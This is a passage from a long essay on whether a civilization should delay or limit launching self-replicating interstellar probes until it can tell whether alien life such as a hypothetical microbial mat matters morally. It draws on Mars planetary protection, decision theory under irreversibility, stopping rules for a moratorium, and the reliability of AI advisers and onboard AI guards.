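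The likely explanation came in 2008, when NASA's Phoenix lander discovered that Martian soil contains about 0.5 per cent perchlorate, a reactive salt. McKay and colleagues argue that cosmic rays turn some of it into hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. Like microbes, hypochlorite breaks down the nutrients, releases carbon dioxide and is destroyed by heat. Laboratory experiments have reproduced how the gas release on Mars changed over time. Nobody has yet reproduced the loss of activity in storage, although McKay and colleagues think it reasonable to expect hypochlorite to decay in those conditions.

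Perchlorate also weakens the original case against life. It would have destroyed organic matter in the instrument's oven, so the failure to find any no longer shows that the soil had none. Gilbert Levin, who led the labelled-release experiment, never stopped believing it had detected life. Benner (2025) still classes the gas release as a "life-positive" result and attributes the textbook view to a misinterpretation. Most scientists doubt this, but Scientific American's *Looking for Life on Mars* concedes that the issue has "never been fully settled". McKay and colleagues have the stronger case because their explanation relies on a substance known to be in the soil, though they accept that it doesn't show that Mars is lifeless.

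Viking tested Martian soil for life using a sensible control, but the decisive evidence for interpreting its results came 32 years later, when another mission measured the soil's chemistry. Viking's designers also had to choose the nutrients in advance, so the experiment could have missed any organism that didn't eat them. A scout sent to another star would need to study the local chemistry first and then devise new experiments itself, since a follow-up mission might take centuries to arrive.

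All three investigations were about whether something was alive. A biocentrist would have the main answer as soon as scientists confirmed living microbes on Mars. Someone who cares about sentience would still have almost everything to learn, because neither a gas nor a mineral shows whether anything feels. A scout would have to watch how the organism behaves over time, for instance whether it protects injured parts or gives up food to avoid damage. A craft like Starshot's would fly past in hours and record almost nothing of the mat's pulses, which take weeks to cross the planet.

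### Restraint towards life that nobody has found

If an answer takes this long, a civilization needs a way to act in the meantime. Planetary protection already provides one on a small scale. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds, and the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, turns this duty into numbers:

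- A Mars lander that isn't looking for life may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, and no more than 300 per square metre on average.
- A lander that enters a Special Region, where microbes from Earth might be able to reproduce, may carry only 30.
- A mission to Europa or Enceladus, icy moons with oceans beneath the surface, must keep the chance of contaminating the ocean below one in 10,000.

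COSPAR ties these precautions to a "period of biological exploration", when scientists expect to look for native life. For the icy moons, this period lasts 1,000 years from the start of the 21st century.

The disposal of NASA's Galileo spacecraft is an example of the rule. Galileo had found evidence of Europa's ocean while orbiting Jupiter. It was running out of fuel, nobody had sterilised it, and it might eventually have hit Europa, so in 2003 its controllers steered it into Jupiter. The possibility of harming life on Europa was reason enough, partly because the controllers gave up so little by taking the precaution. They didn't need to decide whether Europan microbes existed or would be moral patients.

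These limits would be much too loose for expansion. If self-copying probes reached 100 billion systems and had a one in 10,000 chance of contaminating each one, they would contaminate about 10 million. The limits also cover only accidental contamination, so a probe could comply with all of them while dismantling the mat with sterile tools.

Another weakness is the reasoning behind the rules. *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* (Stoner, 2017) reports that COSPAR justifies its policy by the risk to later research, and that people in the field generally treat it as good professional practice rather than a moral duty. *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices* (Tavares, Buckner and colleagues, 2020) objects that microbes deserve moral consideration beyond their scientific importance and that contamination would change an alien microbiome irreversibly.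 If the rules exist only to protect research, they lose their purpose when the research is finished, even if there is still life there.

An article in The Conversation argues against giving Martian microbes absolute protection. It recommends a strong precautionary principle at first, but suggests that once scientists have answered their most pressing questions, a great benefit to humanity could justify harming or even destroying the microbes. So people who disagree about how much microbes matter can agree to be careful while they know very little, just as Soryl and Sandberg could agree on a moratorium.

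### When caution gets in the way of learning

Some scientists think this caution is now preventing the discoveries on Mars that it is supposed to protect. Special Regions may be warm and moist enough for microbes from Earth to spread, which also makes them some of the most likely places to find Martian microbes. In *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late* (2017), Alberto Fairén and colleagues argue that planetary protection is a major reason no mission has explored these regions. Astronauts may arrive within a few decades and will inevitably bring microbes, which will make native life harder to identify. Fairén and colleagues therefore want robots to search the most promising places first.

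John Rummel and Catherine Conley, who had both helped run planetary protection, rejected this in *Four Fallacies and an Oversight* (2017). The rules allow a lander into the Special Regions if its makers clean it to the stricter standard, as the Viking teams did by baking their landers. Rummel and Conley wrote that such missions were lacking because Mars scientists had reached no consensus in favour of looking for living organisms and were not convinced that it was a high priority.

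Fairén and colleagues replied in *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* (2018) that this claim is perplexing and unjustified. They cite many publications to show that NASA and the European Space Agency treat the detection of life as their first priority in exploring Mars. But nobody has sent another experiment like Viking's in half a century, which suggests that Rummel and Conley described the agencies' choices accurately, whatever the agencies say they want. Stricter cleaning may be one reason for those choices, because it makes a mission more expensive.

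The dispute over Mars resembles the objection to waiting at home, since in both cases restraint seems to keep us from gathering the evidence that would show whether restraint is necessary. Fairén and colleagues want to send clean robots soon, and Rummel and Conley want the robots to be cleaner, but neither side proposes settling the planet to get the evidence. Cleaning is never perfect, and Stoner thinks some microbes have almost certainly survived on the landers already there, probably dormant. Even a scout can do some harm, so its makers would have to limit what it touches.

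### Whether science should go first

Stoner offers a general rule for such cases, the principle of scientific conservation. It allows a destructive or highly invasive investigation only if the investigation doesn't threaten what is valuable about the object, scientifically or otherwise, and no adequate gentler method is available. One of his examples is a student who cut down a bristlecone pine in Nevada in 1964 to recover a drill that had stuck in it. The tree had 4,844 rings, which made it the oldest known living organism. Another example is the unwrapping of mummies. Archaeologists used to do this, but a scanner can now show them a mummy's jewellery and even its tattoos without damage, so the practice is no longer defensible.

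Stoner argues that human settlers on Mars would constantly spread microbes and might make questions about native life impossible to answer, while robots can do the research adequately. He concludes that people should not colonize the planet. He accepts that a weightier moral reason could override the principle behind this conclusion, but he finds none in the usual arguments for settlement.

In his reply, *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb grants for the sake of argument that colonizing Mars would break the principle, but he thinks human survival outweighs it. He imagines a newly discovered pyramid that contains our best hope of a cure for cancer, which nobody can retrieve without destroying the building. He thinks most people would go ahead even with only a 30 per cent chance of success. He argues that if saving many lives can justify destroying the pyramid, improving humanity's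 chance of survival can justify contaminating Mars. Stoner has since denied, in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, that there is any duty to make the species last as long as possible.

Gottlieb also assumes that the principle doesn't merely require scientists to go first, because such a rule would change nothing. By the time people can settle Mars, they will have studied it for decades. If Stoner meant that all possible research must be complete before anyone settles, Gottlieb would reject that too, since a catastrophe might come first.

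Haramia, in *Why We Need Space Ethicists*, defends a science-first rule. She argues that when two worthwhile projects are compatible only in one order, people should carry them out in that order, because preventing a valuable project is worse than delaying one. If settlers go first, they may make it impossible to study an untouched Mars, but if scientists go first, the settlers can still follow.

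Her rule fits other stars better than Gottlieb's reply does. A civilization that can send a self-copying probe to a star may not have studied the star's planets, because a scout would have had to make the same journey. Requiring scouts to go first would therefore change a great deal. Survival is also a weaker reason not to wait than it is in the case of Mars, because settlements within the home system could provide much of the protection Gottlieb wants.

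However, both rules protect objects of study, so they would protect an important fossil as readily as the mat. They can justify looking before building, but they can't settle what to do once a scout has reported that the mat may be a moral patient and scientists have learned all they wanted from it.

### When information comes only from acting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting is worth more when a decision can't be reversed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they considered someone who must decide whether to develop a piece of land, knowing that development is permanent and that better information about its benefits will arrive later. Only an owner who has preserved the land can use that information. A calculation that compares only today's best estimates leaves out this advantage, so it makes immediate development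 look better than it is, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

In their model, information arrives over time, whatever the owner does. If information comes only from acting, an owner who does nothing keeps the option open but never learns how to use it. In that case, the option value comes from actions that produce the information while leaving the main decision open. For example, an oil company can't learn what lies under a seabed by waiting, but it can drill a test well before building a production platform.

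The following illustrative example applies this to expansion. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the systems within reach contain moral patients that nobody has noticed. Expansion is worth +1 if they don't and −5 if they do, and staying at home for ever is worth 0. Launching now is then worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.40

If the civilization knew the answer first, it would launch only if the systems had no moral patients, so the expected value would be 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. Study at home has a 20 per cent chance of providing the answer. If it fails, the civilization launches anyway, because launching without the answer has an expected value of 0.40 and not launching is worth 0. Scouts have an 80 per cent chance of providing the answer, but using them lowers the expected value by 0.05.

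| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.9 − 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Study at home, then decide | 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Send scouts, then decide | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.05 | 0.75 |

If the objection is right and we learn nothing from study at home, the value of that option falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the same as launching now. The value of sending scouts stays at 0.75. The example leaves out the time scouts take, but a scout that travelled 10 light-years at a tenth of light speed could report after about 110 years. With the lower extinction risk used in the break-even test, that delay would reduce the expected value by only about a tenth of 1 per cent.

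The result is more sensitive to the chance of moral patients. If that chance were 20 per cent instead of 10, launching now would be worth −0.20, so the civilization should stay at home whenever it failed to get an answer. Studying from home would be worth 0.16 and sending scouts 0.59.

The scouts' accuracy also matters. The table's figures apply only if scouts never mistake a moral patient for something else. If they made that mistake half the time, sending them would be worth 0.55. If they made it every time, sending them would be worth 0.35, which is worse than launching now, because the civilization would have spent resources on scouts and learned nothing useful. Even a scout that recorded every pulse in the mat would fail if nobody at home knew how to interpret the recording. The value of sending scouts therefore depends partly on philosophical work on octopuses, slime moulds and machines.

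One objection to sending scouts is that builders would learn things too. Suppose the civilization divides its expansion into ten equal parts, which either all contain moral patients or all contain none. It builds in one part and waits to learn whether moral patients are there before deciding about the rest. If builders are as likely as scouts to find out, this plan is worth 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.76, slightly more than sending scouts.

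That small advantage depends on self-copying probes stopping after the first part. A 5 per cent chance that they carried on would reduce the value to about 0.74. The plan also means taking a one in ten chance of wronging whoever lives in the first part in order to find out whether anyone does. A scout that is clean and keeps its distance can look for the same evidence without taking that chance.

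The objection therefore counts against waiting at home, but it supports sending scouts rather than expanding. The builders would have no special advantage over scouts in studying the mat. Eruptions injure it from time to time, so a scout could learn how it responds to injury by watching the next one.

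## Deciding when the question is settled enough to launch

Suppose a scout has watched the microbial mat through several eruptions and sent home everything it recorded. Biocentrists and ratiocentrists still disagree about whether the mat is a moral patient. If the civilization promised to wait "until the question is settled", someone must now decide whether the question is settled.

That promise could mean at least four things. The civilization could wait until everyone agrees on what makes something a moral patient, until people with different theories agree on which beings count, or until it has a launch policy acceptable under every theory with serious support. It could also set a date, review what it has learned by then, and decide whether to wait longer. Under any of these rules, the probes could leave too early or never leave.

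### Waiting for agreement on a theory

Full agreement on what makes a being matter morally would be the most satisfying way to settle the question, because the probes could then apply a sound theory to beings nobody had imagined. But it is hard to say who could certify that agreement. A vote among philosophers would show only what philosophers believe, and other people might not accept their authority over so large a decision.

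Unanimous agreement may never come. Suppose 100 delegates must all accept a theory, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting the right one. The chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6 per cent. If 90 votes were enough, the chance would be about 99 per cent. But the lower threshold also makes it easier to approve a false theory. For example, 90 out of 100 free men in Aristotle's Athens would probably have voted that slavery was acceptable.

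Even a unanimous vote could come too early. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, computer scientist Wei Dai's online essay about human philosophical failings, argues that the result of reflection depends on the path people take. Everything they learn changes how they understand what they learn next, so two slightly different versions of the same process could end in fierce disagreement. If that is right, a civilization might unanimously adopt ratiocentrism because of the order in which its people learned things, and its probes could then strip the mat's ocean floor without anyone at home objecting.

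### Waiting for agreement on verdicts

People often agree about a case for different reasons. A biocentrist thinks an octopus matters morally because it is alive. Someone who relies on sentience thinks it matters because it probably suffers, and someone who relies on agency thinks it matters because it pursues aims. They can all agree to forbid a probe from injuring an octopus without sharing a theory. A panel with members from each school could work through a published list of cases, and anyone could check whether their answers matched.

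Whoever writes the list of cases can strongly influence the result. If the list contains only octopuses, dogs and rocks, the panel may soon agree on nearly everything and declare the question settled. But the theories differ most on strange organisms, and interstellar expansion could encounter many of them.

If the list includes the mat, the panel may never finish. More evidence might persuade the members who rely on agency or sentience, but the biocentrist would count the mat whatever its pulses mean. One such case could delay every launch, including launches to systems with no life. The panel could prevent this by telling the probes to avoid whatever it can't agree about, but its members would then agree on a policy rather than on the mat's status.

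### Waiting for an acceptable policy

Suppose the policy lets probes take lifeless asteroids but requires them to leave the ocean floor alone. The biocentrist can accept it because the mat survives. People who base moral status on sentience or agency can accept it because the mat might feel or have aims. A ratiocentrist may think it wasteful to give up an ocean floor to protect the mat, but the policy wrongs nobody.

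| Ground of moral concern | Is the mat a moral patient? | May probes strip the ocean floor? | May they take asteroids and leave the mat alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agency | Unknown | Not on present evidence | Yes |
| Sentience | Unknown | Not on present evidence | Yes |
| Reasoning | Probably not | Probably | Yes, though it wastes resources |

This is much the same kind of agreement as Soryl and Sandberg reached on a moratorium, and it doesn't require deciding whether the mat matters morally. A panel of ethicists could certify that each theory permits the policy, but engineers would also have to certify that the probes can carry it out, because a rule protecting the mat won't work if the probe classifies it as a mineral film.

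The panel could finish too early by deciding that an inconvenient theory lacks serious support. If it dropped its biocentrist, for example, it might let probes strip any living thing that sends no signals. It might also never finish, because someone who thinks untouched worlds have value in themselves could object to taking even asteroids, while someone who thinks there is a duty to spread life could object to any further wait. No policy, including waiting, would satisfy both. The panel therefore has to define "acceptable" as something weaker than ideal, such as "not a grave wrong", before it knows which launches the definition would allow.

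### Setting a date and reviewing the evidence

A fixed-term delay ends on its set date, even without agreement. A review body then decides whether to extend it by asking whether another term would improve the criteria for moral patienthood enough to justify the losses from waiting longer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the criteria have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, that wrong criteria would destroy half the value of the expansion, and that each century of study removes a tenth of the remaining chance of error. The first century reduces that chance to 27 per cent, which gains 1.5 per cent of the expansion's value. At the lower extinction risk in the break-even test, waiting a century loses about 0.1 per cent, so the reviewers should extend the wait. The gain shrinks by a tenth each century. After 26 centuries it falls below the loss, and the reviewers should allow the launch with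 about a 2 per cent chance of error remaining. If launching would remove an extinction risk of 1 per cent a century, they should allow it after five centuries, when the chance of error is still about 18 per cent.

Real reviewers couldn't observe these percentages, but they could record today's verdicts on 100 hard cases, including the slime mould and the mat, and count how many changed between reviews. If 12 verdicts changed in the first century, four in the second and none in the third, further study at home would probably add little. That still wouldn't show that the verdicts were right, since most people's acceptance of slavery also hardly changed for many centuries.

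A fixed-term ban can therefore expire too early, either because the date was arbitrary or because people had stopped questioning their criteria. It can also become permanent if reviewers renew it out of habit. Requiring all 100 delegates to agree before the ban is lifted would let one cautious delegate keep it in force forever, while requiring all of them to agree before it is renewed would let one impatient delegate end it. Deciding by majority would remove both vetoes.

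Some writers on the long-term future favour temporary arrangements. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary. COSPAR's 1,000-year protection for icy moons is a precedent for time-limited restraint. In a forum comment about pausing AI development, Dai asks why there should be only one pause. An early pause could build the institutions and set the precedent for later ones. The same could be true of pauses on launches, since inspectors who had monitored one would know how to monitor the next.

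Review might continue after launch. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that an AI on each probe enforce a short list of prohibitions, which legitimate authorities could update later. It accepts that probes may have to wait until people have reflected enough to write the list. It also warns that rules that are too hard to change may block moral progress, while someone may alter rules for bad ends if changing them is too easy. Updates also reach distant probes late, so being able to correct the list after launch is only a limited reason to accept a shorter review.

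A fixed term seems to work best if the reviewers look for an acceptable policy. They would have to decide by a set date, but they could do so without settling the dispute between biocentrists and ratiocentrists. For the mat, they would ask whether the probes could recognise it and leave it alone. If so, the mat would no longer be a reason to wait, even though nobody would yet know what it was.

### Objections to a very long halt

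In a 2021 essay, Robin Hanson argues against the long reflection as a whole. He says irreversible change is ordinary, because people's many small choices tend to move together and within a few decades can add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks that coordination would deserve the name "world government".

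He also thinks people living under the halt would grow used to a static world in which they mostly discussed values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the halt required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal. On this view, requiring full agreement on a theory would be the worst end condition, because it would give everyone a veto.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that a civilization would have to make some of the decisions it wanted to think about before it could reach such a state. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, for example. Asking 500 generations to make sacrifices for their distant descendants might require people to live much longer, so that most participants would see the result. Both are momentous changes that the reflection ought to examine before they are made.

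Stocker also doubts that philosophers could solve ethics in isolation. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Stocker thinks this view treats ethics too much like pure mathematics. The historian Thucydides, for example, wanted to write something of permanent value, but he could do so only because of the time he lived in and the pressures he faced. Philosophers who worked during the halt might also defend the society that supported them, as Aristotle did.

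There may also be no single answer to find. Stocker follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that good values can be incompatible. Two thousand years of shared history have not reconciled classical ideals of the state with Christian morality. Stocker also asks why people who had managed to spend 10,000 years on a collective philosophy project would ever want to stop.

### Halting one kind of launch

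These are strong objections to halting all irreversible change, but a ban on launching self-copying probes is far narrower. People could still irreversibly change their governments, bodies, religions and cities. They could also build telescopes and send scouts. Hanson concedes that people might be able to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, so that they could think longer about especially important actions. A moratorium on launches with a review date could be one such limited slowdown.

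Ord makes a similar point in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He says Hanson is attacking a straw man, because Ord and MacAskill proposed delaying radical choices, such as building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or spreading humanity across the galaxy, and not banning all new technology until the reflection was over. Hanson's reading has some basis, though. In *The Precipice*, Ord's examples of choices that should wait included genetic improvements to human biology, and preventing those worldwide would require supervising a great many laboratories and clinics.

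The narrower ban also answers Stocker's worry about isolation, because moral philosophers would go on arguing in a society that still had wars, inventions and political movements, and that received reports from other worlds. His doubt about a single answer would defeat a plan that waits for everyone to accept the same theory, but it is a much less serious problem for a policy that people can accept for different reasons. People would also have reasons to end the debate, since most of them wouldn't do philosophy for a living, and those who wanted to expand would have good reason to press for a decision.

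Hanson's worry about government becomes more serious as launches become cheaper, because inspectors might have to watch factories throughout the Solar System. After five centuries of a ban, people might also be proud of their restraint and treat any proposal to launch as a betrayal. A majority vote wouldn't help then, because most people would oppose launching regardless of the evidence. The reviewers could at least publish beforehand which findings would lead them to approve a launch, so that later generations could tell whether they were still weighing evidence or defending a custom.

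### Whether people are ready to judge

Whether the wait ends early or late, the outcome depends on the quality of the people deciding. Dai thinks more time alone would not be enough. In his view, people have no workable moral framework, since the main theories all have serious problems. He also thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easily misled by plausible arguments. He sees much of what they call morality as a competition for status that discourages careful thought. He prefers "self-correction" to "reflection" because people would have to change as well as think.

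His main source of hope is that people have made progress on these problems over a very long time, although nobody quite understands how. He wants to preserve the conditions for that progress and to stop anyone from gaining the power to derail it permanently. Ord largely agrees. He credits philosophy, politics, religion and civil society with great moral improvement over thousands of years, and he would let that untidy process continue rather than formalize it. Ideally, he says, it would last thousands of years. He regards millions as an upper bound, because a longer wait would begin to lose an appreciable share of the future.

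Another commenter is less impressed by the record, arguing that moral behaviour spread because it came to require less sacrifice and bring more reward. A rich person today can pay for services that a noble in 1526 might have wanted slaves for, and most people who say they oppose cruelty to animals still pay for it. The commenter seems at least partly right. A civilization that needed the mat's ocean floor would find it harder to admit that the mat was a moral patient than one with plenty of other material would. Reviewers might therefore judge better if they had no stake in what the probes would take.

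Ord would first make humanity safe from catastrophe and then let it think. But Dai believes humanity can't be secure until it has largely finished correcting itself, partly because people might stop early out of collective overconfidence. That danger applies to every stopping criterion that relies on people feeling sure. It is a reason to judge the criteria by their results on difficult cases and to distrust the confidence of the people who wrote them.

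### What capable AI advisers would change

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In a reply below the group's announcement, one commenter imagines a version of Hanson's problem: under a stricter halt to AI, talks about restarting drag on and seem unlikely ever to reach agreement, while a secret project comes close to superintelligence on its own.

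The scenario also includes rules for settling space, among them bans on torture and slavery. Its supplement on space governance says that someone would have to define these terms, and that this may take considerable reflection by advanced AI. It lists exactly what counts as a negative experience as one of the difficult questions. A probe's makers would have to answer the same question before they could say whether an eruption hurts the mat.

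A critic in the discussion argued that if AI systems could answer that question, they could probably answer most other philosophical questions soon afterwards. The critic asked why we shouldn't then have them work out what an ideal civilization would look like before negotiating over space. The critic also objected that the plan seemed to assume that a superintelligent AI would automatically be good at philosophy.

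One of the scenario's authors replied that the systems might be competent enough to solve nearly all the problems, and that using them this way is basically the right move. But the author agreed that this competence may be very hard to achieve and may not come by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. In the scenario, many people work for years with AI of roughly human ability and, with luck, make progress on the problem. The two sides therefore disagree more about how far a plan can rely on people achieving this competence in time than about whether it comes by default.

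If they did achieve it, the wait could be far shorter. Stocker considers a planet-sized computer that could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. All the human thinking in history amounts to about 10<sup>36</sup> operations, so the computer could do that much thinking a million times every second, and a reflection that would take people 10,000 years might take it days. But Stocker cautions that building such a machine could itself set civilization on a disastrous path. The comparison also measures only the amount of thinking, not its quality, and repeating Aristotle's reasoning about slavery a million times would not have improved it.

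Building a competent adviser could take a long time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks some AI risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. One of his examples is AI welfare, which may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. The mat presents the same difficulty, so people may need to understand consciousness better before they can tell whether an adviser understands it.

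Even a perfect adviser could not deduce what lives under a distant ocean, and the scout in the earlier example took about 110 years to report. If people built and tested their advisers while the scout was away, and the advisers interpreted its report in a week, the delay would still be about 110 years. Advisers could shorten the delay from centuries to days for questions that depend on argument alone, but for questions about a particular organism, they could save time mainly by working out beforehand what the scout should look for.

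### Checking the advisers' verdicts

People can check the answers to some problems they couldn't solve themselves. A computer may take years to factor a very large number, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together. No similar calculation will confirm an adviser's report that the mat feels nothing. A persuasive adviser with a false theory could even produce the full agreement that some people want to wait for, especially if Dai is right about how easily plausible arguments mislead us.

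People could test an adviser on cases that researchers understand better than the mat. They might withhold the results of the octopus experiment and ask the adviser to predict them, or describe the behaviour of the short program that prints messages of distress and see whether the adviser attributes suffering to the program. An adviser that failed would be a poor judge of the mat, but one that passed could still be wrong about it. Its makers should therefore also ask which observations would change its verdict and have the scout look for them.

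An AI adviser may also have a stake in the answer. It might itself count as a moral patient under broad criteria, while the company that owns it might benefit from narrow ones. Its makers could train it, deliberately or not, to favour the answer they prefer. The reviewers should therefore know who built the adviser and how, and should include people who would lose nothing if it is wrong.

Consulting a second adviser helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two advisers each give the wrong verdict in 10 per cent of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, a verdict they agree on is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time. If they learned from the same human writings and share eight out of every ten mistakes, it is wrong about 8.3 per cent of the time, so the second opinion adds very little. Nearly everything people have written about suffering concerns humans and other animals,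 so two advisers that learned from it could easily make the same mistake about the mat.

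## Comparing delay with limited and restricted launches

The argument for delay needs a seventh premise in addition to its original six: that no option between launching and waiting is better than waiting. A civilization whose advisers can't agree about the mat has several options of this kind. It could send machines that only observe, or machines that build using only lifeless rock. It could also reserve distant systems without using them, launch slow probes and radio its conclusions to them later, or put a guard on every probe.

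### Sending only scouts

Scouts protect the mat from almost everything except contamination, and they leave every later choice open. Their main weakness is that there can't be many of them, because scouts don't copy themselves and each one has to come from home. A civilization that launched 1,000 a year would need 100 million years to send one to each of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars.

Scouts can therefore visit only a sample of systems. Suppose they visit 300 and find no moral patients. If the sample is fair and the scouts never miss anything, the civilization can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one system in 100 has any. Among a billion systems, up to 10 million could still have something like the mat. The earlier payoff example avoided this problem by treating the whole region as a single case, which one good report could settle. If the civilization has to judge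 each system separately, either a scout must visit each one before the builders arrive or the builders must check it themselves.

A rule that allowed only scouts would also be hard to police. According to Centauri Dreams, Freitas first proposed a huge fusion-powered craft, then imagined probes no larger than sewing needles, each carrying at least one artificial general intelligence and able to start building from materials on the surface where it landed. An inspector could not tell from such a probe's size whether it was only a scout, so the inspector would have to find out what it could make and whether someone could later send it instructions to make more.

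Scouting also delays expansion. While the scouts travel, galaxies keep receding, stars keep burning, and a rival at home can launch builders. A civilization that only ever sent scouts would learn a great deal about other places but never use them. That may be a fine outcome on Ćirković's view that advanced civilizations don't need an empire, but it is a poor one for anyone who thinks expansion would do great good.

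### Expanding only into systems that look lifeless

Builders could start expanding at once if they settled only systems where a check found no life. The check can mistakenly reject an empty system, which wastes resources, or pass an inhabited one, which may wrong whoever lives there. Suppose it rejects 20 per cent of empty systems and passes 10 per cent of inhabited ones, and that one system in 1,000 has moral patients. An expansion through 100 billion systems would then skip about 20 billion empty ones and ruin about 10 million inhabited ones, compared with 100 million without the check.

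The check probably wouldn't work that well on strange life. A probe that looks for familiar biosignatures will detect nearly all the worlds whose life resembles Earth's and miss nearly all the worlds with mats, rather than missing a random tenth of inhabited worlds. Its designers could instead tell it to avoid anything that ordinary chemistry and geology fail to explain. That rule would probably protect the mat, whose damaged regions regrow faster after each eruption. But it would also exclude many dead planets with puzzling rocks or gases, as the disputes over Mars and K2-18b suggest. Broadening the check to detect more kinds of life will therefore leave more empty systems unused.

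The civilization also has to decide how much of the mat's system to leave alone. Taking the asteroids and sparing only the mat's planet might not protect the mat. A probe that surrounded the star with solar collectors could freeze the mat's ocean without landing there, and one that moved asteroids carelessly could send some into the planet. Skipping the whole system is simpler and easier for outsiders to verify, but it gives up more material.

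Stone considers a related restriction in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, his follow-up to the post on how interstellar travel could doom a civilization. Machines would harvest energy from other stars, but no people or other independent powers would live there, so nobody there could start a disaster that destroyed the galaxy. There would also be no settlers with a motive to dismiss the mat as slime. But if the machines dismissed it themselves, nobody would be there to object.

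A lifeless-only rule restrains only those who follow it. If a civilization skips the mat's system, a rival can still take it.

### Claiming systems without using them

A claim is supposed to prevent that. The civilization would register a system, keep others out and postpone the decision about using it. It could hold an inhabited system in trust for whatever lives there. Antarctica is an encouraging precedent. Stone points out that people once expected to mine it, divide it and use it for strategic control, but later decided it was worth more as a pristine place for wildlife and research. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 helped by freezing existing territorial claims without recognising or cancelling them.

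Claims to other stars would have weak authority, however. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* imagines a treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other major powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. That treaty should count for nothing today, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for people alive now and did not realise what they were giving up. Both objections apply to a claim made this century, which would also be made without consulting the mat.

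An undefended claim also can't stop a rival from using the system. If a rival ignored a claim 1,000 light-years away, the news would take 1,000 years to reach home, and the rival's builders could have finished long before then. A guard stationed in the system could respond at once, but it would have to be strong enough to defeat self-copying builders. It would probably need local material to become that strong, so a stronger defense would leave less of the system unused.

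Letting the first to claim a system keep it may also start the race that claims are supposed to prevent. As one remedy, the space governance supplement to the *AI 2040* scenario suggests handing out resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. People who had had longer to think about which beings matter would then set most of the terms. This would help the mat only if its system was not in the first tenth.

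*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* also favours opening space to claims gradually, but does not give a detailed scheme. A commenter on the proposal identifies a difficulty with any such plan. The result of a negotiation depends on what each party would get if the talks failed. On Earth, the fallback could be existing property rights without war, but unclaimed space has no equally obvious fallback. The parties might therefore have to start by settling some of the hard questions they had hoped to postpone.

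### Launching while the debate continues

Radio travels faster than any probe, so a civilization could launch first and send its conclusions later. Suppose a probe leaves for a system at distance *D* and travels at speed *v*. It arrives after a time *D*/*v*. A message that leaves home *t* years after the probe travels at light speed, *c*, and arrives at *t* + *D*/*c*. The message gets there first if

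*t* < *D*/*v* − *D*/*c*

The right side is the correction window, the time the makers have to change their minds before the probe reaches its destination.

| Distance | At 10% of light speed | At 50% of light speed | At 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 90 years | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| 100 light-years | 900 years | 100 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 light-years | 9,000 years | 1,000 years | 10 years |

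The 9,000 years in the table are nearly as long as the debate MacAskill imagined, and the probe is travelling throughout. Slow probes therefore leave time to deliberate after launch, but there is less time when the destination is closer. A probe sent to Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed could receive a correction before arriving only if the correction was sent within 38 years of launch.

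Stops for copying give the makers more time to correct what happens in distant systems, but not in the first one. With hops of 5 light-years and 1,000 years of copying at each stop, the front takes about 210,000 years to advance 1,000 light-years. The makers would therefore have about 209,000 years to correct what happens at that distance, but only 45 years for the first star. If the debate took longer than that, its early mistakes would harm whatever lived nearby.

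A slower probe gives its makers more time to send corrections, but a faster rival can overtake it. On a journey of 1,000 light-years at 99 per cent of light speed, a probe is nearly safe from rivals, but its makers have only about ten years after launch to send a message that will reach it before it arrives. A civilization that launches early to secure a region therefore can't also count on a long debate after launch, unless the probes wait for instructions at their destination.

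Every copy must also receive the message and obey it. If each of 1,000 probes has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent. If one probe didn't comply and its line doubled every 500 years, it would have more than 1,000 descendants after 5,000 years. *The most important thing we'll ever do* warns that nearly every past society made serious moral errors and that settling space could replicate ours. A correction would not prevent this if it was sent too late or the probe's receiver was broken.

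Much therefore depends on what a probe does when it receives no signal. If it proceeds, the mat could lose its ocean floor because of a broken antenna, whereas if it waits, the same fault only leaves one system unused. Waiting is much safer for the mat, but if the civilization that launched the probes dies out, they will wait forever, and the civilization will have lost the insurance against extinction that may have been its reason for launching early. A compromise would let a probe that had received no signal for a fixed period take only lifeless asteroids.

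Stone suggests that a central site could send updates on newly discovered dangers and on moral theories to the AI systems running each settled star. Someone must control that transmitter, and he calls the site a dangerous single point of failure. Whoever captured it could tell all of these systems that no alien beings matter morally.

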